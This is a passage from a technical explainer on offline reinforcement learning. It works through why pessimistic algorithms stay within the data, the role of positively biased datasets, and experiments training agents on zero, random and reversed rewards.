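The value of always choosing steady is 0, so any $R$ above 1/9 makes the learner choose steady. Its true return is then 10, the highest possible. Without the penalty, it would rush and earn nothing. Rushing later is still worse than always choosing steady, because a delay only shrinks the negative value $1 - 9R$ towards zero.

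Ordinary caution would not be enough in this example. The lowest training reward is 0, and a learner that assumed it would receive 0 forever in B would still rush, since 1 is more than 0. The penalty must therefore make leaving the data look worse than even the lowest recorded reward would suggest.

If the training reward is the true reward with its sign reversed, steady loses a point at each step and is worth −10. Suppose rush still earns 1. The learner now chooses steady only if $1 - 9R$ is below −10, so $R$ must exceed 11/9, or about 1.2. Any $R$ above 11/9 is enough for every training reward between −1 and 1, because rush is worth at most $1 - 9R$ and steady at least −10.

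The result also depends on the learner taking future rewards into account. With a discount factor of 0, rushing is worth 1 and steady is worth 0 whatever the penalty, because the steps in B no longer count.

Behaviour cloning fails for a similar reason. Suppose rush makes up 40% of the recorded actions in A. A clone that copies this proportion has a $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, chance of still being in A after ten steps, and its expected true return is about 1.3 out of 10. Every action it takes in A has support in the data, but it cannot learn that rush ends the record. Li and colleagues note that cloning needs a stronger condition to stay within the support, such as data made up of complete episodes.

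### Doing well under every reward that fits the data

To prove that an algorithm has this tendency, Li and colleagues need a definition that covers penalties, pruning and adversarial critics alike. They start from the fact that a dataset says nothing about rewards outside its support. The *data-consistent reward class* contains every way of filling them in, within limits:

$$\mathcal{R}_R(\tilde r) = \left\{\bar r:\; \bar r = \tilde r \text{ on the support},\;\; -R \le \bar r \le 1 \text{ elsewhere}\right\}$$

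In the example, all of these rewards agree about steady and rush in state A. Some give the agent a point for each step in B, and others take away $R$ points.

An algorithm is *R-admissible* if, with high probability, the policy $\hat\pi$ that it learns satisfies the following for every comparison policy π:

$$\max_{\bar r\in\mathcal{R}_R(\tilde r)}\left[J_{\bar r}(\pi) - J_{\bar r}(\hat\pi)\right] \le \mathcal{E}(\pi,\mu)$$

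If the data cover π, the error $\mathcal{E}(\pi,\mu)$ must shrink to zero as the dataset grows. An admissible learner therefore does nearly as well as any covered policy under every reward in the class, including the one that assigns the lowest values outside the data. The learner must be more pessimistic when $R$ is larger.

The restriction to covered policies is essential. If B gave a point per step, rushing would be worth 10 and steady 0. If B took away a point per step, rushing would be worth −8. No policy does well in both cases, but the definition does not require the learner to match rushing, because the data do not cover it.

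For problems with finitely many states and actions, Li and colleagues give proofs for versions of several existing algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI, VI-LCB and MOReL. They only outline the argument for MOPO. Their proofs can treat the whole class at once because its members agree on every recorded reward, so the dataset and the policy the algorithm learns from it are the same under all of them.

### The proof of the survival instinct

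Proposition 2 of Li and colleagues connects admissibility with the constrained problem. Write $\pi^\dagger$ for the solution of that problem, which collects the most training reward without ever leaving the support. Now relax the constraint and allow up to δ discounted steps outside. Let κ(δ) be the extra training reward that this allowance makes possible. The proposition assumes that κ(δ) never exceeds some number $K$ and that it falls to zero as δ does. If the algorithm is $(K/\delta + 2)$-admissible, then with high probability

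$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger) - J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon_n \quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{out}}(\hat\pi) \le \delta + \kappa(\delta) + \varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ vanishes as the number of records grows. In other words, the learner collects almost as much training reward as $\pi^\dagger$ and spends almost no time outside the data.

The proof, in slightly shortened form, begins by putting a price on leaving. The theory of constrained optimisation supplies a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, at which no policy gains by exceeding the allowance. For every policy π,

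$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi) - \lambda\,(T_{\text{out}}(\pi) - \delta) \;\le\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger) + \kappa(\delta) \qquad (1)$$

The right-hand side is the training reward of the best policy that stays within the allowance. If we put $\pi^\dagger$ into the left-hand side, the inequality reduces to λδ ≤ κ(δ), because $\pi^\dagger$ spends no time outside. Therefore λ is at most $K/\delta$.

Next, construct a reward that equals $\tilde r$ on the support and subtracts a further λ + 1 everywhere else. Training rewards are never below −1, so the new reward is never below $-(K/\delta + 2)$. It therefore belongs to the data-consistent class, and the learner must do nearly as well under it as $\pi^\dagger$, which never pays the penalty:

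$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger) - \left[J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi) - (\lambda+1)\,T_{\text{out}}(\hat\pi)\right] \le \varepsilon_n \qquad (2)$$

The first half of the proposition follows at once, since removing the learner's penalty can only make the left-hand side smaller. For the second half, apply (1) to the learner's policy and add it to (2). The training rewards cancel, which leaves

$$T_{\text{out}}(\hat\pi) + \lambda\delta \le \kappa(\delta) + \varepsilon_n$$

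Since λδ is not negative, the time outside is within the stated bound.

In the example, the policy $\pi^\dagger$ always chooses steady. Rushing at the start earns one point of training reward and leads to nine discounted steps outside, so an allowance of δ adds δ/9 points and the multiplier λ is 1/9. With a penalty of λ per step outside, rushing and steady both earn 0. The actual penalty is λ + 1, so rushing earns 1 − 9 × 10/9 = −9 while steady still earns 0. A learner with almost no regret under this penalised reward can therefore hardly ever rush.

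### How much pessimism is enough

The required $R$ is much higher when a tempting action is only slightly risky. Suppose rush leads to B only one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves the agent in A, and the training reward is still 1 each time. Each rush now leads to an average of 0.09 discounted steps outside the data, so $R$ must exceed 1/0.09, or about 11, for steady to look better. This is a hundred times the original threshold. A value of $R$ that keeps an agent within the data in one task may therefore be too low in another where departures are rare and the training reward for risking them is high.

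The support is also less clear-cut in practice than in theory. In the constrained problem, a pair that makes up one in a million records counts the same as a common one. But pessimistic value iteration gives the rare pair nearly the full penalty, so with limited data the learner will tend to avoid rare actions as well as unrecorded ones.

### What the argument assumes

Li and colleagues assume single-policy coverage, meaning that the coverage ratio $C_{\pi^*}$ of the policy that is best under the true reward is finite. This guarantees that at least one policy, the best one, stays within the data. If we delete every record of steady from the example, the only recorded action leads to B, and no policy satisfies the constraint. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states more generally that when this kind of ratio is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without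 further assumptions. The assumption doesn't restrict who collected the data or how well they acted, and the records can come from several policies.

The argument also assumes that the algorithm finds the policy it is looking for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores how hard this may be. The example has two actions, and the danger is one step away. But in a long task, a penalty for leaving the data at step 500 has to pass back through hundreds of estimates before it affects the choice at step 1. A neural network may fail to carry it that far, and then the learner can leave the data even though the ideal version of its algorithm would not.

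Finally, Proposition 2 does not involve the true reward. Suppose state A has a third recorded action, "idle", which keeps the agent in A with a training reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0. The data still cover the best policy, which is always to choose steady. But a pessimistic learner now idles for ever, because idling earns the most training reward within the data, and its regret is 10. Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, which this dataset lacks.

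## When staying within the data produces good behaviour

A pessimistic learner whose data cover the best policy can still learn a bad one, as the idling agent did. The learner does well if every policy that stays within the data is good, or if the training reward is higher for the good ones than for the bad. Li and colleagues formalise this condition as *positive data bias*, which depends on the data, the true reward and the class of training rewards, but not on the learning algorithm.

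### The definition

In the constrained problem of the previous section, the policy $\pi^\dagger$ collects the most training reward possible without leaving the support. A real learner only comes close to this, so the definition allows a tolerance δ. Let $\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the set of policies that earn within δ of $\pi^\dagger$ under the training reward $\tilde r$ and spend at most δ discounted steps outside the support. The data distribution μ is *1/ε-positively biased* with respect to a reward class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ if, for every δ ≥ 0,

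$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\left[J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\right]\le \varepsilon+O(\delta)$$

For every training reward in the class, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem has a regret of at most ε plus a constant multiple of the tolerance. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite when ε is 0.

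The steady-and-rush example has an infinite bias for every training reward between −1 and 1. An agent that rushes at step $t$ earns no true reward from then on, so it loses $10 \times 0.9^t$ points of true return and spends $9 \times 0.9^t$ discounted steps outside the data. Its regret is therefore always 10/9 of its discounted time outside the data, so an agent that spends almost no time there has almost no regret.

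For the class of all bounded rewards, ε is the regret of the worst policy that stays within the support. A training reward of zero gives every such policy the same score, so the inner maximum covers all of them, and no other training reward can lead to greater regret. The reversed reward leads to the same regret, because it makes the learner choose the worst of these policies.

A designer who wants protection against every reward therefore has to remove every bad way of staying within the data. Adding records does not help once the data cover the best policy, because new state-action pairs can only create more ways to stay within the data. Li and colleagues conclude that a large and varied dataset can make an offline learner more sensitive to errors in its reward, although many researchers recommend collecting the most exploratory data possible.

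### Where positive bias comes from

Their Proposition 3 gives three sources of positive bias: a nearly correct reward, data collected by a good policy, and the practice of stopping bad episodes during data collection.

Suppose each training reward in the class is within $\varepsilon_1$ of a shaped version of the true reward on every recorded pair, but may be wrong by any fixed amount elsewhere. Then ε is at most $2\varepsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. With γ at 0.9 and an error of 0.01 per step, the learner loses at most 0.2 points out of a possible 10. The factor of two is there because the training reward may underrate the best policy by 0.01 per step and overrate the learner's policy by the same amount. Errors outside the support affect only the $O(\delta)$ term, because the learner spends little time there.

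If an optimal policy produced the data, the learner can stay within the support only by acting optimally, so the bias is infinite for every bounded reward. If the policy was deterministic but not optimal, ε is that policy's regret. If the policy sometimes acted at random, ε can be larger than its regret, because the support then contains several actions and the learner may choose the worst of them every time.

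The third source is *length bias*, in which longer recorded episodes are better. It often arises unintentionally. Li, Misra and colleagues point out in *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a web page about the same work, that people collecting data have limited time and commonly stop and reset an agent that is making no progress. Others step in to prevent accidents, and both practices end bad episodes early.

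In its general form, the length-bias condition says that any policy that spends almost no time outside the support has low regret. This nearly repeats the definition, so the proposition adds two more concrete conditions. One is that every recorded pair has a true reward within ε′ of the maximum. The other uses $V^*(s)$, the best true return obtainable from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$, the best obtainable after first taking action $a$. It requires that, for every recorded pair,

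$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le \varepsilon'$$

The paper's statement of the condition swaps the two terms, which would make the condition true of any dataset, but the proof uses the order given here. Under either condition, ε is at most $\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$.

Both conditions keep bad actions out of the record altogether, which is stricter than necessary. Rush costs 10 points of true return, yet recording it does no harm. A lemma in the appendix to the paper covers such cases. For each action, count the extra discounted steps outside the support to which it commits the agent. If every action that adds fewer than α such steps costs at most β in true value, then a policy with at most δ discounted steps outside has a regret of at most

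$$\frac{\beta + \delta/\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

Steady adds no steps outside the data and loses nothing, while rush adds nine such steps. So we can set α to 9 and β to 0, which gives 10/9 of δ, the same figure we found directly. This is why stopping bad episodes works. The bad action can stay in the record as long as the record does not show how to continue after it.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Li and colleagues offer a condition that is easier to check, which is that every recorded episode that runs to the last step must have a true return close to the best possible. Shorter episodes can have any return. The proof treats every path through the support as if it had been recorded whole, but a learner can also join pieces of different episodes, so the condition has to hold for these combined episodes too. Suppose ten people each record a full episode with one mistake, each at a different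 step, and each mistake lowers the return by 0.1 points before the episode rejoins the usual path. Every recorded episode is within 0.1 points of the best, but a policy that makes all ten mistakes also stays within the support, and it loses one point.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate length bias with an agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top-right corner and can move forward, turn left or turn right. It earns 1 point when it first reaches a key, loses 1 for touching lava, and loses 0.01 for any other action before it reaches the key. An episode lasts 20 steps. The key is an *absorbing* state, meaning that the agent stays there once it arrives.

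The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best path to the key. In the other 400, it walks into the lava, and the recording stops there. Pessimistic value iteration trained on this dataset reached the key with a true return of 0.92, the highest possible, whether it was given the true reward, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the reversed reward. A clone that took the most common recorded action in each state copied the 400 bad episodes, walked into the lava and scored −1.19.

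The records contain no action taken from the lava, so the algorithm gives that state its lowest permitted value. Under the reversed reward, touching the lava gives +1 and reaching the key gives −1, but the lowest permitted value is −2 or less, and the path through the lava still scores worse than the path to the key. The algorithm did not need its penalty for rare actions because the world is deterministic.

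The result depends on how the researchers recorded the episodes. They ended every unsuccessful episode at least one step early, so only episodes that reached the key lasted all 20 steps. Otherwise, an agent that wandered until time ran out would last as long as one that reached the key, and a learner with a reward of zero would have no reason to prefer the key.

### The main theorem

The main theorem combines positive bias with the earlier result that pessimistic learners stay within the support. Assume that the training rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the data cover the best policy and are 1/ε-positively biased for the reward class, and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough for Proposition 2 to apply. Then, for every training reward in the class, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies two guarantees with high probability:

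$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon + O(\iota)$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\left(\hat\pi \text{ has visited an unrecorded state by step } t\right) \le \iota$$

Here $\iota = \delta + \kappa(\delta) + \varepsilon_n$ is the bound from Proposition 2 on time spent outside the data. It shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows.

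The first guarantee is about performance and the second is about safety. If we read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after each step, the left-hand side of the second guarantee is the probability that the agent enters an unrecorded state before the process stops. With γ at 0.99 and ι at 0.02, the agent has at most a 2% chance of entering an unrecorded state in a run that lasts 100 steps on average.

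The proof is short. Proposition 2 places the learned policy in the set $\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\iota)$, and every policy in this set has low regret by the definition of positive bias. The theorem assumes positive bias, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular dataset has this property. That expectation has to come from knowing how the data was collected.

The theorem formalises the claim by Li and colleagues that offline reinforcement learning is *doubly robust*, meaning that either a correct training reward or positively biased data is enough for good behaviour. They borrowed the name from methods for estimating a policy's value from logged data, which need only one of two components to be correct.

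Training with the correct reward is a special case of positive bias. If the class contains only the true reward, $\varepsilon_1$ is 0, and any data that cover the best policy are infinitely biased. At the other extreme, if every policy that stays within the data is good, the class can contain every bounded reward. In many cases between these extremes, the training reward is wrong about some things, but an agent that stays within the data cannot act on those errors. The thermostat example, with its penalty for using electricity, became one of these cases once we deleted the records of a cold room with the heater off.

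### Idling and terminal states

Adding records of a single action can remove the bias. The idle action has a training reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0. Adding records of it raises ε from 0 to 10 for the class of all bounded rewards. More pessimism makes no difference, because idling never leads outside the data.

A training reward that is higher for steady than for idle solves the problem, but the possible loss depends on the size of the gap. If steady earns $g$ more than idle in each step, a policy within $\delta$ of the best can idle for up to $\delta/g$ discounted steps, and it loses one point of true return for each. With $\delta$ at 0.05 and $g$ at 0.5, the loss is at most 0.1 points. With $g$ at 0.01, it can reach 5 points, half of the total. The $O(\delta)$ in the definition hides the factor $1/g$, so if the data may include idle, the reward class must exclude rewards that barely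 distinguish idle from steady.

We can also make the original example fail without adding an action. Suppose we remove idle and the log now marks B as a *terminal state*, which ends the episode and has value 0. Rush is then worth 1 under the training reward, because no penalty is subtracted, and steady is worth 0. The agent rushes and loses the full return of 10, however large the penalty $R$ for leaving the data. Marking B as terminal has the same effect as adding records of an agent that stays in B forever with reward 0, so an agent that rushes no longer leaves the support.

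This explains why Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions from the hopper data when they trained on wrong rewards. With those transitions included, an agent could "stay within support by falling". In tasks where a robot arm has to reach a goal, they instead marked success as terminal, so that reaching the goal would count as surviving. To do this, they had to know which endings were good.

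Terminal states cause similar trouble in imitation learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined algorithms that reward an agent when a classifier labels its behaviour as an expert's. These algorithms implicitly value terminal states at zero. One common form of the reward is always positive, so the agent may move in loops to prolong the episode instead of finishing the task. Another is always negative, so the agent tends to end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, adapts an example from that paper in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or leave for a terminal state. Each step is worth +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well in the second version even if it has learned nothing about the task.

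Something other than pessimism can therefore cause good behaviour under a wrong reward. If a log marks falls as terminal, random rewards between 0 and 1 encourage a hopper to stay upright, because every further step adds to its return. The reversed reward is a better test of whether pessimism is the cause, since it mostly penalises staying upright and moving forward.

### The expert who rarely errs

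Suppose an expert chooses steady 99% of the time and idles by mistake the other 1%. The expert's true return is 9.9 out of 10, and the best policy's coverage ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which is almost perfect. But because the data include some idling, a pessimistic learner that gets 0.5 for idling and 0 for steady will idle all the time, given enough records. A clone that copies the expert's proportions keeps a return of 9.9. Li and colleagues acknowledge that imitation can work well in such cases even though the data have no positive bias.

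The learner does so badly because support depends only on whether the behaviour policy ever takes an action, not on how often. The usual condition, as *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) states it, rules out only the actions that the behaviour policy never takes.

Frequencies contain information that the support leaves out. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analysed a rule that makes a single repeated decision by picking the most frequent recorded action. The rule ignores rewards, so no training reward can mislead it. If the best action makes up more than half of the data, the rule's expected regret falls exponentially with the number of records. For our expert, their bound is below one in ten million after ten records. But the rule fails when bad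 actions are in the majority, as in the grid world, where pessimism succeeded.

With finite data, pessimistic algorithms also take frequency into account, because they penalise rare actions more. Suppose the expert leaves 1,000 records, 990 of steady and 10 of idle, and the learner subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from each step's reward, as pessimistic value iteration does. Idle then scores 0.5 − 0.32β per step and steady scores −0.03β, so the learner chooses steady if β is above about 1.8. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, both penalties are ten times smaller, so β must be above about 18 for the learner to choose steady. A learner with β at 3 therefore behaves well on the small dataset and idles on the large one. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data, where the frequencies no longer matter. At the opposite limit, where the penalty grows ever larger, a pessimistic algorithm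 picks the most frequent action, as Rashidinejad and colleagues note.

A small dataset may also miss a rare action by chance. A sample of 100 records has about a 37% chance of containing no idling, and a learner trained on such a sample will do well whatever its reward.

Algorithms that explicitly restrict actions to the support need a cutoff for how rare an action can be. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines the support of a state as the actions that the behaviour policy takes with a probability above some threshold. In our expert's data, a threshold of 2% excludes idle and restores the infinite bias, but a threshold of 0.5% includes idle again. When actions are continuous, as with the hopper's torques, a dataset seldom contains the same action twice. The algorithm then needs a model of the behaviour policy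 to estimate the support, and an error in this model can admit a bad action or exclude a good one.

The alternative is to keep the learner's action frequencies close to those in the data, which directly limits how often it can idle. This has a drawback if the behaviour policy was poor. Mao and colleagues prove that such a constraint limits how much the learner can improve on the behaviour policy's return, and that a tighter constraint allows less improvement. In the grid world, a learner that closely imitated the data would walk into the lava most of the time.

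### Good demonstrations and safe records

Data with positive bias are thus quite different from expert data. Someone who collects the steady-and-rush data by rushing 40% of the time earns a true return of about 1.3 out of 10, yet the data have infinite bias. The expert who idles 1% of the time earns 9.9, but the resulting data give no protection against a wrong reward.

Safety requires less of the data. The theorem's second guarantee is that a pessimistic learner will probably visit only safe states, whatever its training reward, if the records contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay among them. The policy that collected the data can be unsafe. The hopper does fall during data collection, for example, but Li and colleagues explain that each recording ends when it is about to fall. A designer can also delete unsafe states from the data afterwards.

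A safe agent may still be useless, like one that idles in A for ever. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives a more realistic example, a maze in which the recorded agent travels to randomly chosen places. Performance fell significantly when the researchers replaced the rewards with zeros or a constant, whereas the algorithms did well without reward information on datasets containing only expert behaviour. In the maze, an agent can stay within the data by following any recorded route, but it cannot learn from those routes where the designer now wants it to go.

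### Why the data alone cannot settle it

A designer cannot establish positive bias from the recorded states and actions alone, because the same log can occur with different true rewards. In the log that contains steady and idle, for example, the training rewards are 0 and 0.5. If the designer actually wants the agent to idle, the true rewards of the two actions swap, but the log, its support and the training rewards stay the same. The agent still idles, but its regret falls from 10 to 0.

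Li and colleagues' proposed bias score has the same limitation, because it uses the true reward to measure how well agents perform after training on wrong rewards. This is possible on a benchmark, where the true reward is known, but not in a task where nobody has managed to write one down.

Without a true reward, a designer can still test how much the training reward matters by training agents on zero, random and reversed rewards. If the agents all behave the same way, the data probably determine the behaviour. Somebody then has to watch that behaviour and judge whether it is good. This requires knowing what is wanted, but judging one policy is often easier than writing a reward that ranks all policies correctly. An operator who stops bad episodes during data collection needs the same kind of knowledge, and has to apply it before any agent has been trained.

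## Experiments that trained agents on wrong rewards

To find out how much good behaviour depends on the reward, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on offline datasets. They replaced the recorded rewards in one of three ways: with zero at every step, with a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, or with the true reward with its sign reversed. They then scored the trained agents by the true reward.

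### Datasets and algorithms

Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL, a widely used collection for offline learning. They cover three simulated bodies: hopper, walker2d (a two-legged walker) and halfcheetah (a two-legged runner whose episodes always last 1,000 steps). Each body has five datasets. A random policy produced the *random* data, a partly trained policy the *medium* data, and a well-trained policy the *expert* data. The *medium-replay* data were collected while the partly trained policy was learning, and the *medium-expert* data are half medium and half expert. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

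Li and colleagues compared five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, CQL, IQL and the decision transformer. Their proofs cover only ATAC and PSPI. IQL has no explicit pessimism but often behaves cautiously. The decision transformer predicts the next action from recent history and a target return, and has no form of pessimism. The researchers used a behaviour clone as the baseline. For each combination of algorithm, dataset and reward, they trained ten agents and ran each for 50 episodes.

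### How the data affected the scores

ATAC's scores on three of the datasets show how much the effect varies:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

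The hopper-medium data have a strong length bias, with an episode's score almost proportional to its length. The recorded episodes last an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. With each of the wrong rewards, ATAC's agents lasted more than 997 steps on average and scored about twice as much as the recorded behaviour.

The hopper-medium-replay data come from many versions of a policy, so they contain more ways of staying upright, including some slow ones. With the wrong rewards, ATAC's agents still lasted more than 900 steps on average but scored much less than with the true reward. The effect was clearer with PSPI, whose agents lasted the full 1,000 steps with the reversed reward but scored 31.0, against 101.4 with the true reward. This is as expected from the constrained problem, since a reversed reward favours the slowest way to stay within the data.

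Every episode in the halfcheetah data has the same length, so survival doesn't indicate how good the behaviour is. ATAC scored well below the clone with all three wrong rewards. The agents trained on the reversed reward scored 41.0, close to the 40.7 that the partly trained policy averages in its own dataset, so they probably learned to behave like that policy, which produced the worse half of the data.

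On walker2d-expert and halfcheetah-expert, all five algorithms reached roughly expert level with every wrong reward, although neither dataset has an obvious length bias. This matches the theory's prediction for data collected by an optimal policy.

The decision transformer shows that an algorithm can be robust to a wrong reward without being pessimistic. On halfcheetah-medium-expert it scored between 78 and 81 with every reward, including the true one. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it does not explicitly maximise returns. Wrong rewards harmed its performance much less than ATAC's, but it also benefited less from the true reward.

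### Settings chosen with the true reward

Every algorithm except the decision transformer has one or two settings that control its pessimism. Li and colleagues tried up to four combinations of these settings for each dataset and each reward, and kept the combination whose agents scored highest under the true reward. They then trained the ten agents for the final results with new random seeds.

A designer who has only a wrong reward cannot choose settings this way. The experiments therefore show that some level of pessimism can make a wrong reward harmless, but not how the designer would find that level. Choosing settings by the reversed reward could favour those that let the agent behave badly.

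The selected settings fit the theory. With the reversed reward, ATAC did best at its most pessimistic setting on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with only 4 with the true reward. A designer who distrusts a reward could therefore choose more pessimism, but this is not a reliable rule, since the agents trained on zero rewards did best at the least pessimistic setting on hopper-medium.

Two training runs per setting were also too few to choose the best setting reliably. When PSPI learned from hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, the selected setting averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in the ten final runs.

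The tuning makes the failures more convincing, because the halfcheetah agents lost to the clone even with the best setting available.

### Removing the falls

Because Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the hopper and walker2d data only when they trained on wrong rewards, the hopper rows in the first table change the reward and the data at once. To separate the two, they also trained agents on the true reward with the falls deleted:

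| Algorithm and dataset | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper-random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| ATAC, hopper-medium | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| IQL, walker2d-medium | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

On hopper-random, ATAC appears to do three or four times better with zero or random rewards than with the true reward, but most of this advantage comes from deleting the falls from the data. The reversed reward still gives a higher score. The random policy in the data falls after 22 steps on average, while the agents trained on the reversed reward stayed upright for 959 steps. Their score of 30.5 is far below an expert's, so they learned much more about staying upright than about hopping forward.

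The deletion has the opposite effect on CQL. On walker2d-medium, CQL collapses even with the true reward once the falls are deleted, so its collapse with wrong rewards may not come from sensitivity to the reward. IQL does better with the wrong rewards than with the true one on the same reduced data. Li and colleagues suspect that training these two algorithms becomes unstable when no recorded episode has a marked end. The deletion makes little difference for ATAC on hopper-medium, so the main result there still holds.

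Deleting the falls also uses knowledge of the task. D4RL's hopper episodes end when the body drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast, and somebody wrote these rules because falling is bad. The choice of records therefore still gave the agents trained on zero rewards information about the true reward.

### Robot arms and the mark of success

Li and colleagues ran the same test on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. For each task they recorded 10 episodes of a scripted policy and 100 episodes of the same policy with random noise added to its actions. They tested the trained agents on goals that did not appear in the data.

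ATAC inserted the peg in 82% of trials after training on the true reward, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with reversed rewards. The clone inserted it in 58%. ATAC did worse on other tasks, such as opening the drawer, where it succeeded in 72% of trials with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards, while the clone succeeded in 88%. Clones did well on many of these tasks, which is unsurprising because the data came from a scripted policy that can already do them.

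The standard version of Meta-World runs every episode for 500 steps, whether or not the arm succeeds, and Li and colleagues say that data from it generally have no positive bias. Their results therefore depend on their choice to mark success as terminal. A program that can detect success could also have supplied a correct, though sparse, reward.

Even with success marked, the reversed reward was a hard test. The researchers had rescaled the true reward to lie between −1 and 0, so the reversed one lies between 0 and 1, and a failing arm collects it for all 500 steps. Suppose it earns the full point each time, and the algorithm gives whatever follows the last recorded step the lowest value its settings allow. With the discount factor of 0.998 that Li and colleagues used for these tasks, this value is −1,000, and failing is worth

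$$\sum_{t=0}^{499} 0.998^t - 0.998^{500}\times 1000 \;\approx\; 316 - 367 = -51$$

Success has a value of 0 from then on, so the arm should prefer it. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for the hopper, the lowest value would be −200, which discounting over 500 steps would shrink to about −1. Failing would then have a value of about 98, so the arm should prefer to fail.

### Deleting unsafe steps

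Li and colleagues also tested the claim that an agent trained on safe data will behave safely. They used the 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets, which record a cost for each unsafe step. In these tasks, a simulated robot or car must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. The researchers deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true reward. They counted an agent as safe if its total cost stayed within a fixed limit.

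ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks, once with a cost exactly at the limit, and PSPI was safe on 6. Choosing the best specialised safety algorithm for each task gave safe results on 7. These algorithms had learned from all the data and the recorded costs. Simple deletion was therefore about as good as specialised methods at keeping costs down, though it sometimes earned less reward. In the robot's easier pushing task, for example, ATAC earned a normalised reward of 0.18 and the specialised algorithm earned 0.33.

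ATAC and PSPI failed on all four circle tasks, with costs from 2.4 to 6 times the limit. A specialised algorithm was safe on one of them, so at least that task can be done safely. The safety guarantee requires a safe policy that stays within the data, and deleting the unsafe steps may have left none. Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that safe policies are hard to learn from these datasets. They call the results preliminary. They chose the settings by measured reward and cost, so a designer would need a way to test agents safely before relying on this method.

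### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues turn the wrong-reward results into a score for each dataset. If $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible true return, the score is

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{reversed}}),\; 0\right\}}$$

where each $J$ is the true return of agents trained on that wrong reward. The denominator estimates the regret ε from the definition of positive bias. If the worst of the three agents does as well as the best possible policy, the score is infinite.

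With 100 as the best return, the scores calculated from ATAC's results are about 12 for hopper-medium, 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. The score is infinite for hopper-expert and walker2d-expert.

The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. CQL's worst result on hopper-medium is 36.9, which gives the same dataset a score of 1.6. A low score can therefore mean that the algorithm failed to use a bias in the data. The estimate can also be too high, because it tries only three rewards, while the definition takes the worst case over a whole class of them. Tuning the agents by their true score raises the estimate further.

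### A less favourable test, and repairing the reward

In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) also trained agents on reversed rewards and got much worse results. They used 12 of the same D4RL datasets, leaving out the expert ones. IQL's average score fell from 59.8 with the true reward to 14.0 with the reversed one, and CQL's fell from 60.5 to −0.3. A third algorithm, TD3+BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, fell from 58.2 to 7.7. With reversed rewards, all three scored below the clones, which averaged 39.5.

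On halfcheetah-medium with the reversed reward, IQL scored 35.4 in *Mind the Gap* and 34.7 in the larger study, but CQL scored 4.1 in *Mind the Gap* and 42.7 in the larger study. The most likely explanation is a difference in pessimism. The larger study had selected the most pessimistic of its four settings for CQL, while *Mind the Gap* relied on published code and earlier papers' scores. Falls cannot explain the gap, because halfcheetah episodes never end early. An offline algorithm at its usual settings does not always perform well when trained on a reversed reward.

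*Mind the Gap* responds to wrong rewards by repairing them. Its method, Reward Gap Minimization (RGM), uses a single expert episode as evidence of what the designer wants. It adds a learned correction $\Delta r$ to the given reward $\tilde r$ and solves one problem inside another:

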